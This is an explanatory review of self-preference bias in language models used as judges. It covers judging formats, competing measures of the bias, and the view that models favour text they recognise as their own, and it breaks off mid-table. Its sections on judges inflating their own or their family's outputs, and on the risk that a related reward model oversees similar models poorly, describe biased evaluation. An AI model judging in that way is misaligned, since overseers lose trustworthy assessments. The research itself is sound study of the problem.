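# Self-preference bias in language models that judge their own model family

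## How language models are used as judges, and the first signs that they favour themselves

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate its own text above text from other sources when the quality of the text does not justify the higher rating. Researchers began to study it because language models now do much of the evaluation for researchers and companies. A *model judge* is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of language models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call the use of model judges the standard practice for assessing model outputs.

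Language models are used as judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. A simple program can't replace the raters, because much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a travel blog post or a piece of advice, has no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of whether a language model could. It compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, but GPT-4 still agreed with a human rater about as often as another human did.

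### Three formats

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. One question in Zheng and colleagues' study asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and requests three examples. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model without chat training, repeats a phrase about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chat model that the researchers built from LLaMA-13B, discusses interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, picks Vicuna's answer.

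In *direct scoring*, the judge sees one output and grades it. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade news summaries for qualities such as coherence, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). When they widened the scale to 100 points, the grades bunched at round values such as 90 and 95, and the judges rarely used most of the range below 60.

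*Rubric scoring* splits the verdict into several written criteria, and the judge answers yes or no to each. If a user asked for a reply without commas, for instance, one criterion could be that the reply contains none. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chat, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 such criteria, some of which take points away when the model's answer meets them.

In pairwise comparison, the number of verdicts needed grows with the square of the number of models, so 15 models make 105 pairs. Direct scoring can miss small differences, and its grades may shift when the judge model changes. Rubric scoring does not depend on the order of answers or the calibration of a scale, so Pombal and colleagues thought it might also be less prone to self-preference, and tested this.

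### Why judge and judged are so often related

The few companies that make models strong enough to judge well also make many of the models being judged. Public leaderboards had this problem from the start. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench column and came first in it, with 8.99 out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 followed with 7.94 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 with 7.90. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, also put GPT-4 first, but they placed Claude-v1 clearly above GPT-3.5. The two rankings are based on different questions, so the reversal doesn't show whether GPT-4 was impartial, but with only 0.04 points between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, even a slight bias in the judge could change their order.

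Developers still use their own models to judge their other models. OpenAI scored its gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench using the benchmark's original grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to *MeditronFO* (2026). *MeditronFO* graded the same model with Google's Gemma-4-31B. Its scores were 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's scores at low reasoning effort on the full test, 11.6 higher on the hard portion and 6.4 lower on another portion. A judge from the same family is evidently not always more lenient, and leniency can vary with the type of criterion.

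Language models also act as judges during training. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, list several methods in which a model assesses itself or other models. In reward modelling, a model's scores determine which outputs are reinforced. In constitutional AI, a model gives feedback on outputs according to a written list of principles. In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and then revises it. According to Pombal and colleagues, rubric judges now also supply training rewards. A later section covers the dangers of training a model on the verdicts of a judge from its own family.

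Automated safety testing is a newer use of model judges. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model converses with the model under test and a judge model then rates the transcript from 0 to 1 on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* is a version built with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic relied on an automated behavioural audit when it described Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as its "most aligned model to date". Some of these tests use judges from more than one company. According to the third-party notes *Petri*, the scores for Claude Mythos Preview were averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so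 one of the three judges came from the same family as the model under test.

### Position bias and the swap

Researchers have to account for *position bias*, a judge's tendency to pick an answer because of its place in the prompt, before they can look for favouritism in pairwise comparisons. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question of MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75.0% of cases, partly because of the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But Panickssery and colleagues found the same bias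 with summaries from different writers, where GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases when the order changed, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Meta's Llama 2 in 89%.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and otherwise called a tie. Panickssery and colleagues instead averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. Pombal and colleagues still swapped the order in 2026, but used a slightly looser rule that also counted a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Swapping cancels a preference for a position in the prompt, but not a preference for a particular writer's text, because that preference follows the text to either position.

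Length and style can also sway a judge. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating each answer's list in different words, the padding misled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a test in which wrong answers have equations and step headings while right answers are plain text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that the effect of length differs between model families. A family that writes long answers and also rewards length could therefore appear to favour itself simply because it prefers longer answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position bias, length bias and self-preference in judges that handle images as well as text.

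### What "self" means here

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. It is a bias only when the quality of the outputs does not justify the higher rating. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from the judge's developer and model line. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 favouring answers from systems built on GPT-4 when human assessors see no real difference in quality. Family boundaries are not clear-cut. Pombal and colleagues count Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B as members of the same family, but note that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs.

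*Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or people. Panickssery and colleagues, who set out these terms, use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, perhaps under different prompts. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself. Under these definitions, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, for instance because the text has some property that the judge rewards in anyone's writing. Whether recognition drives the preference is one of the main disputes in the field.

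### The findings of 2023

Three studies in 2023 reported that language models used as judges seemed to favour their own answers. In all three, this bias was hard to separate from answer quality, because the models with the strongest apparent self-preference were often good writers. GPT-4 ranked first on most lists that year, so an impartial judge would often have picked its answers too.

Zheng and colleagues were best placed to deal with this, because they had human votes on the same answers. They compared six models' win rates under each judge with their win rates under the human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers used a term from social psychology, "self-enhancement bias", but did not conclude that they had found it, because the data were limited and the differences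 small. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models compared with the humans, so the gaps might reflect a general difference in taste. A controlled test would have required putting one model's answer into another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing evaluations, later examined the released votes and reached a slightly firmer conclusion. GPT-4 agreed closely with the experts on all models, but it did seem to have a slight bias towards its own model's answers.

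In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models for six biases, including self-preference. They collected the models' answers to 50 questions and had the models judge one another's answers in pairs, under aliases such as "System Star" and in both orders. They counted self-preference when a judge picked its own answer in both orders, which a judge choosing at random would do about a quarter of the time (their figure is 0.24).

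| Judge | Picks its own answer, aliases shown | Picks its own answer, real model names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Koala | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| InstructGPT | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Vicuna | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Falcon | 0.05 | 0.11 |

GPT-4, ChatGPT and Koala (a small chat model from Berkeley) favoured their own answers well above the rate expected by chance, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and Vicuna were close to it. Very low rates may reflect position bias, because a judge that chooses by position has few verdicts left in which to favour itself. Falcon picked whichever answer came first in both orders 74% of the time. Llama 2 and Koala often failed to return a usable verdict. Position bias also makes the column with real names hard to interpret. GPT-4's rate fell from 0.78 to 0.06, but its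 position bias rose sharply at the same time, so it had hardly become a fairer judge.

Koo and colleagues conceded that ChatGPT's answers may have been better, but offered two arguments against this explanation. First, all the models scored nearly alike, between about 0.81 and 0.86, on an automatic measure of how closely each answer resembled a reference answer. But this measure barely separates the strongest model of 2023 from models with 7 billion parameters, so it is probably too blunt to show whose answers were better. Second, several judges preferred their own answers when judging the same pool of pairs, so they must contradict one another. This holds when GPT-4 and ChatGPT are compared directly, since at most one can be better. But each model was compared with about fourteen others, most of them weaker. If GPT-4 wrote the best answers and ChatGPT the second best, both could correctly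 prefer their own nearly every time. Length may also explain some of ChatGPT's preference, since its own answer was the longer one in 75% of the cases where it preferred itself.

The third study used a different type of judge. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, did not ask a model for its opinion at all. They looked at scoring methods that take the probability a model assigns to a text as the measure of the text's quality:

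$$\text{score}(h)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(h_t\mid h_{<t},\,S)$$

Here *h* is a summary of *m* tokens (words or pieces of words), each *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it, and *S* is the comparison text, either the original article or a human-written summary. The researchers ran 20 such scorers on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news datasets. The scorers and the models that wrote the summaries came from six groups: BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, FLAN-T5 and Cohere.

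Scorers tended to give their highest marks to summaries from the model they were built on. The effect was strongest when scorer and writer matched in size and in fine-tuning (additional training on a particular dataset), and it was much clearer when the scorer saw only the article, without a human summary. Liu and colleagues concluded that every scorer they tested had the bias. However, their results also show other influences of similar strength. Several GPT-based scorers gave high marks to BART's summaries, which were among the longest. T5 scorers trained on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, rated BART models with the same training above plain T5 models, so a shared dataset could matter more than a shared model family.

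The researchers had human quality ratings for only about a hundred articles in each of two collections. These ratings covered few of the models, and the researchers accepted that they could not support a firm conclusion. In one collection, the experts gave BART's summaries an average of 4.57 out of 5, T5's 4.52 and GPT-2's 3.57. By that measure, a T5 scorer that ranked T5 above GPT-2 was correct. Panickssery and colleagues also objected that the models in this study differed too much in ability for anyone to control for the quality of the summaries.

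Even with current models, a judge's higher scores for its own work may partly reflect the quality of that work rather than bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten current models choose sets of ingredients for a story and then rate all the sets on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the largest gap in its own favour, with an average of 4.88 for its own sets and 3.79 for everyone else's, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's sets among the best. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared judges' votes for themselves with their votes for another model in the same position, and only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

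## How the bias is measured, and why methods disagree

The amount of self-preference a study reports depends heavily on what it compares the judge's votes with. Suppose a judge chooses between its own answer and another model's on each of 100 questions, and exactly one answer in each pair is right.

| | Votes for its own answer | Votes for the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 66 | 4 | 70 |
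| Its own answer is wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

In the formulas below, $s$ is 1 when the judge votes for its own answer and 0 when it votes for the other. $g$ is 1 when the judge's own answer is better and 0 when it is not. Many researchers instead set $s$ to the probability that the judge assigns to a vote for its own answer, which leaves the formulas unchanged.

### Raw share and merit

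The simplest measure is the share of votes that the judge gives itself, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs:

$$\text{raw share}=\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{66+18}{100}=0.84$$

Swapping the order of the answers removes position bias from this figure but doesn't correct for differences in answer quality. A judge that always picked the right answer would still score 0.70. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the same seven opponents for every judge, because a judge with weaker opponents would seem to favour itself more. This makes judges easier to compare, but a judge that writes better answers still gets a higher raw share.

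The obvious correction is to subtract the share of pairs that the judge deserved to win. Roytburg and colleagues define bias in this way:

$$\text{excess over merit}=\mathbb{E}[s]-\mathbb{E}[g]=0.84-0.70=0.14$$

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same subtraction for tasks without an answer key, using the verdicts of three unrelated models to decide which answer should have won. This correction can turn an apparent slight self-preference into its opposite. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of pairs, but the three unrelated models preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly undervalued its own answers.

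Roytburg and colleagues also show that the excess combines two kinds of mistake. Write $m$ for the share of pairs the judge deserved to win, $H$ for the rate at which it votes for its own worse answers, and $L$ for the rate at which it votes for its own better answers. Then:

$$\text{excess}=\underbrace{(1-m)\,H}_{\text{unearned credit}}-\underbrace{m\,(1-L)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}=0.30\times 0.60-0.70\times\frac{4}{70}=0.18-0.04=0.14$$

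The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. If the judge had rejected 18 of its own right answers instead of 4, its excess would be zero, even though it would still have voted for 18 of its own 30 wrong answers.

Random judging also distorts the excess. A judge that chose at random would vote for itself in half of all pairs, so its excess would be −20 percentage points if it deserved to win 70% of them and +40 if it deserved to win only 10%. A weak model deserves few wins, so it looks strongly biased if it can't judge and chooses at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues report an excess of 41.7 percentage points for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the published data and found that the small model voted for its own answer 49.8% of the time when that answer was worse, about the rate expected from random choice.

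Even for a competent judge, the excess of self-picks depends on how good the opponent is. Chen, Wang and colleagues model the judge's chance of picking its own answer as $\sigma(\delta+b)$, where $\delta$ is the true quality gap between the answers, $b$ is the bias and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the answers are equally good ($\delta=0$), a bias of $b=0.5$ raises the chance from 50% to 62%. If the judge's own answer is much better ($\delta=3$), the same bias raises it only from 95% to 97%. Two equally biased judges can therefore get very different scores if one faces closer competition.

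### The judge's right and wrong answers

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took their measure from research on fairness in automated decisions. A classifier offers "equal opportunity" if it recognises deserving cases equally often in every group, for instance among men and among women. Here the groups are answers by the judge and answers by other models:

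$$P(\text{votes own}\mid\text{own better})-P(\text{votes other}\mid\text{other better})=\frac{66}{70}-\frac{12}{30}=0.94-0.40=0.54$$

A value of 0 means the judge picks the better answer equally often whether it or another model wrote it, and a negative value means it undervalues its own answers. A judge that chooses at random scores 0 however good its own answers are, so pure noise doesn't count as bias on this measure.

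Chen, Wei and colleagues look only at the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. Their *harmful rate* is the share of these pairs in which the judge still votes for itself:

$$\text{harmful rate}=P(\text{votes own}\mid\text{own worse})=\frac{18}{30}=0.60$$

The full version computes this rate against each opponent and then averages the results. Since each opponent counts equally, a weak model that rarely beats the judge has as much influence as a strong one that often does. Chen, Wei and colleagues record a tie when the judge picks different winners in the two orders. The tied pair stays in the denominator but does not count as a vote for the judge's own answer, so strong position bias can lower the harmful rate.

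Wataoka and colleagues published the counts behind GPT-4's result, so the measures can be compared on real votes. GPT-4 agreed with human voters on Chatbot Arena in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer.

| Measure | Invented judge | GPT-4, checked against human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 0.84 | 0.90 |
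| Share it deserved | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Excess over merit | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Harmful rate | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | 0.54 | 0.52 |

GPT-4 looks strongly biased by the equal-opportunity difference and almost unbiased by the excess over merit, and both figures are correct. Across 2,238 pairs, GPT-4 voted for its own answer 160 times when that answer was worse and against it 108 times when it was better. These errors nearly cancel, so GPT-4's verdicts raise its own win rate by only about two percentage points, which is the excess. Anyone relying on GPT-4 to notice when its own answer is the worse one needs the harmful rate instead, and that rate is high.

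The word "legitimate" also causes some confusion, because two papers use it for different measures. Chen, Wei and colleagues use it for the share of a judge's votes for itself that were deserved, which is 66/84, or 0.79, in the example. Roytburg and colleagues use it for the share of deserved wins that the judge recognised, which is 66/70, or 0.94. The first figure rises with the quality of the judge's answers even when its votes are random, so a judge that had 70 right answers and voted by coin toss would score 0.70.

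The harmful rate and the equal-opportunity difference share a weakness because both depend on questions that the judge itself got wrong. A model that can't answer a question is often poor at judging other answers to it. It may work through the problem again, repeat its mistake and vote for the answer that matches its own. That vote looks like favouritism even if authorship made no difference.

### The ratio of over-ratings

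A lenient judge passes bad work by everyone, including itself. To separate leniency from self-preference, Pombal and colleagues compare how often a judge over-rates its own outputs with how often it over-rates those of unrelated models. In rubric scoring, the over-rating rate $O(J,G)$ is the share of criteria failed by model $G$ that judge $J$ marks as met:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of }O(J,G)\text{ over unrelated models }G}$$

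A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If the invented judge accepted wrong answers from unrelated models at a rate of 0.53, its ratio would be 0.60/0.53, or about 1.13. To measure family preference, Pombal and colleagues replace the numerator with the average rate for the other models in the judge's family.

A ratio doesn't show how large the underlying rates are. If a judge passed 2 in 1,000 of its own failed outputs and 1 in 1,000 of other models', its ratio would be 2, but the bias would hardly change any score. Pombal and colleagues publish rates that show how much this matters. The rates come from HealthBench, LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is a program test, and IFEval, where a program checks whether a model followed simple instructions.

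| Judge and benchmark | Passes its own failures | Passes unrelated models' failures | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 points | 20.15 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.9 points | 1.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 points | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IFEval | 98.6% | 95.8% | 2.8 points | 1.03 |

GPT-5 on HealthBench has a higher ratio than Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench, but its difference is only about a seventh as large. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of other models' failures, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own. Small counts also make the ratio imprecise. On IFEval, GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria and passed itself on 7 of them, which gives a ratio of 1.47 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

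The ratio also compares different failures, and some may be harder for any judge to spot. A strong model's mistakes may be subtle, while a weak model's are often obvious. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only criteria that GPT-5 and another strong model had both failed. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 5 and 13, depending on which model it was compared with.

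### Separate terms for self and family

Direct scoring produces grades, so researchers can use regression, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a grade at once. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human and model grades for 5,364 outputs from nine models, on six qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. They model the grade $\tilde S$ that judge $j$ gives an output as:

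$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,[\text{own output}]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's output}]+\eta_d+\varepsilon$$

Here $S$ is the average human grade, and each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it fits and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ is how closely its grades follow the human ones, and $\eta_d$ is any shift that comes with the quality being assessed. $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The researchers are interested in $\gamma_j$, the bonus for the judge's own outputs, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$, the bonus for outputs from its family ($F(j)$). The family bracket is 0 for the judge's own outputs, so no output gets both bonuses.

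The invented votes aren't enough to compute these estimates, which require grades for outputs from several models. In a simulated case from Spiliopoulou and colleagues, with $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.25$, a judge gives 0.40 to another model's output of human-rated quality 0.5 and 0.65 to its own output of the same quality. If the judge's own outputs were generally worse, its average grades for itself and for others could be similar, which would hide the 0.25 bonus.

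The regression relies on the human grades to account for quality. If the grades miss real differences in quality, the bonus $\gamma_j$ can absorb them, making a model that writes better than the raters noticed appear biased. Differences in taste between the judge and the human raters can also distort the estimate. Spiliopoulou and colleagues give the example of a judge that likes long answers more than humans do but writes short ones. Its preference for length could hide a real bonus for its own answers.

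Chae and colleagues had no human grades for their sets of story ingredients, so their regression estimates each model's quality from all the judges' scores. With all ten judges included, the estimated average bonus was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that hardly distinguished between sets, probably because this regression, unlike that of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, assumes that every judge spreads its scores equally widely. A judge that scores everything alike also gives its own weak work a normal score, which can be counted as favouritism in the regression.

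### A control response in place of the judge's own

Roytburg and colleagues approach the problem of hard questions more directly. They take a question that the judge got wrong, replace its answer with another model's wrong answer, and ask the judge to vote again. The opposing answer stays the same. Their definition of self-preference is the difference in how often the judge votes for the two wrong answers. Suppose the invented judge votes for the control response on 16 of its 30 failed questions:

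$$P(\text{votes own wrong answer})-P(\text{votes control response})=\frac{18}{30}-\frac{16}{30}=0.60-0.53\approx 0.07$$

Most of the harmful rate is then ordinary error, because the judge would have accepted a wrong answer about as often whoever wrote it. Authorship accounts for only about 0.07, a difference of two votes in thirty, which could easily be chance. Roytburg and colleagues use a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference across questions is larger than chance would explain. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model that had looked very biased, the difference was −0.2 percentage points.

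Matching the answers is the hard part, because one wrong answer can be far more convincing than another, and for open-ended tasks "worse than the opponent" covers a wide range of quality. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether strong judges tended to get strong controls, and found that a judge's overall win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its controls. They also tried using only controls with the same wrong answer as the judge's, and only controls from models of similar ability. The results agreed with the main ones but were less precise.

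On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 voted for the controls 22.8 points more often than for its own losing summaries. GPT-4 may undervalue its own work, or the controls may have been better summaries. A control from the judge's own family would also hide any preference for the whole family. When a judge does favour its own text over the control, the cause is still unclear. The judge might recognise the text, find it familiar or like its style, and the control differs in all these respects.

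### One answer, several judges

It is also possible to keep the answer the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from its own model with the average rank from the other seven:

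$$\text{rank bias}=\left(\text{average rank from outside judges}\right)-\left(\text{rank from the answer's own model}\right)$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive value means the model ranks its own answer higher than others do. If it ranks its answer second and the outside judges rank it third on average, the rank bias is 1. Votes can be compared the same way. If outside judges saw the 100 invented pairs and voted for the judge's answer in 76 of them on average, the difference would be 0.84 − 0.76, or 0.08. This comparison requires no answer key, and a strong writer gains no advantage because every judge sees the same text.

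Ansari and colleagues make the same comparison with scores, but a judge that is lenient to every model can then look biased. Ranks avoid this because a judge can't put every answer first. But a judge that moves its own answer up a place also pushes the other seven down by a seventh of a place on average. If all eight judges did this, ranks would slightly exaggerate the bias, as 8/7 of a place instead of 1. The outside judges also include one relative of each model, which would reduce the measured bias if relatives favour each other.

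Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show algebraically why the comparison has to run across judges. They studied four model families, in which each judge compared outputs from all the families but never its own. They write the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as:

$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is candidate $c$'s general strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that judge $j$ gives it. Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with preference. The strength term cancels if we instead compare different judges' support for the same family, which leaves $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$.

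In their data, scores from the first comparison correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength. Qwen appeared the most biased (0.160), and Yi, the weakest family, appeared unbiased (−0.004). Under the second comparison, both scored 0.076. Both comparisons used the same votes, so the apparent difference between Qwen and Yi came entirely from the choice of comparison. Even the corrected figures may be too low, because the judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted these cases as ties. This removes any real preference along with the position bias.

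Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality, but not for differences in the judges' taste. If a model writes in a style that it also rewards in others' answers, its rank bias will be positive even if authorship has no effect on its judgments.

### Choosing the reference judgement

Most of these measures need a *reference judgement*, an outside standard for which answer is better, and each available standard has its own faults.

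The most reliable way to measure the bias is to check the judge's choices against answer keys or program tests. Chen, Wei and colleagues used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. But few tasks that need a model judge have an answer key. The method also leaves out every pair in which both answers are right or both are wrong. When both are right, the judge has to choose on grounds such as clarity or style, where a preference for its own style could matter most.

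Human raters can assess almost anything, but they often disagree. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, all three raters gave the same grade 81% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Most outputs got high grades, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one of the researchers under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs.

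Even random errors in the reference labels can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a perfect judge votes for all 70 of its right answers and none of its 30 wrong ones, but the human labels are wrong in one pair in ten. The raters then mark 34 of the judge's answers as worse, of which 7 are right and 27 are wrong. The judge votes for itself in 7 of these 34 pairs, so its harmful rate is 0.21 instead of 0. An error rate of one in ten is realistic, since two raters who each made independent mistakes at that rate would agree 82% of the time, close to the 81% that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench.

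Some disagreements have no correct answer. Wataoka and colleagues give the example of a user who asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just listed blue things. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. They call this a typical case of self-preference bias, although they consider both answers good. It could equally be a difference of opinion about how careful a chatbot should be.

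Unrelated models are cheap and can assess any task, but their verdicts need checking too. The three-model panel of Chen, Wang and colleagues gave one model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human raters, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a win rate, so the panel may be good enough for measuring the excess over merit. The harmful rate is more vulnerable to these errors because it depends on knowing which answers were worse.

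Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, try to avoid having to decide which answer is better by testing judges on answers of nearly equal quality. Two reference models grade every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers use only pairs whose average grades differ by at most 0.25. They count how often a judge picks its own answer, then subtract a baseline measured on comparisons that exclude its answers. The grading cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 or more for human raters. But the two reference models' grades for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap the researchers treat as no difference. On deliberately difficult cases, this method and human experts agreed 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

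A reference panel of models is most misleading when it shares the judge's errors, because credit the judge gives by mistake then looks correct. Pombal and colleagues tested for shared errors using criteria that every model's output had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". Judges from five families still agreed more than chance (an alpha of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench), which means they tended to mark the same failed criteria as met.

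Including the judge's own family in the reference panel can make self-preference look smaller than it is. The reference for Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results was a majority vote of five models, one from each family. When they removed the judge's own family from the vote, the self-preference ratio rose from 1.00 (no self-preference) to 1.26 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5. Most other judges' ratios hardly changed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also left out the judge's family when they replaced their human grades with model grades, and their estimates of self-preference and family preference stayed broadly the same.

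## The view that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own

One explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. Panickssery and colleagues, who made the first detailed case for this view, asked whether a model prefers a text *because* it wrote it or only happens to prefer text that it wrote. If recognition is the cause, the bias could appear wherever a model is given its own output, and it should grow as models get better at recognising their own text. Hiding the author's name would not remove the bias, because the judge could still identify the author from the text. The researchers also see a safety risk, because a reward model that gives similar models higher scores would oversee them less well.

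GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarised 1,000 news articles from XSUM, which has one-sentence summaries, and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, which pairs articles with a few lines of highlights. The researchers then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a human. In one prompt, they asked which summary the model had written. In a separate prompt, they asked which one it preferred, without mentioning authorship. The scores below are the average probability that each model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 is chance.

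| Judge | Recognises own, XSUM | Prefers own, XSUM | Recognises own, CNN/DailyMail | Prefers own, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models most easily distinguished their own summaries from human-written ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other two models. GPT-4 was the best of the three at recognising its own summaries and also preferred them most strongly, but three models are too few to establish a correlation.

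To check whether GPT-4's summaries deserved this preference, the researchers had 20 human annotators compare the models' summaries in pairs. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by larger margins. Comparing the annotators with GPT-4 is only a rough check, because GPT-4's scores in the table also cover human-written summaries, which the annotators did not assess. A later section covers a re-analysis of these data that uses control responses.

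### Changing recognition to see whether preference follows

To test for a causal link, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summary out of a pair. They trained on 500 articles from a dataset and tested on the other 500. They report that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 training examples. They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These are GPT-3.5's scores when the researchers trained and tested it on CNN/DailyMail:

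| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognises own | Prefers own |
|---|---|---|
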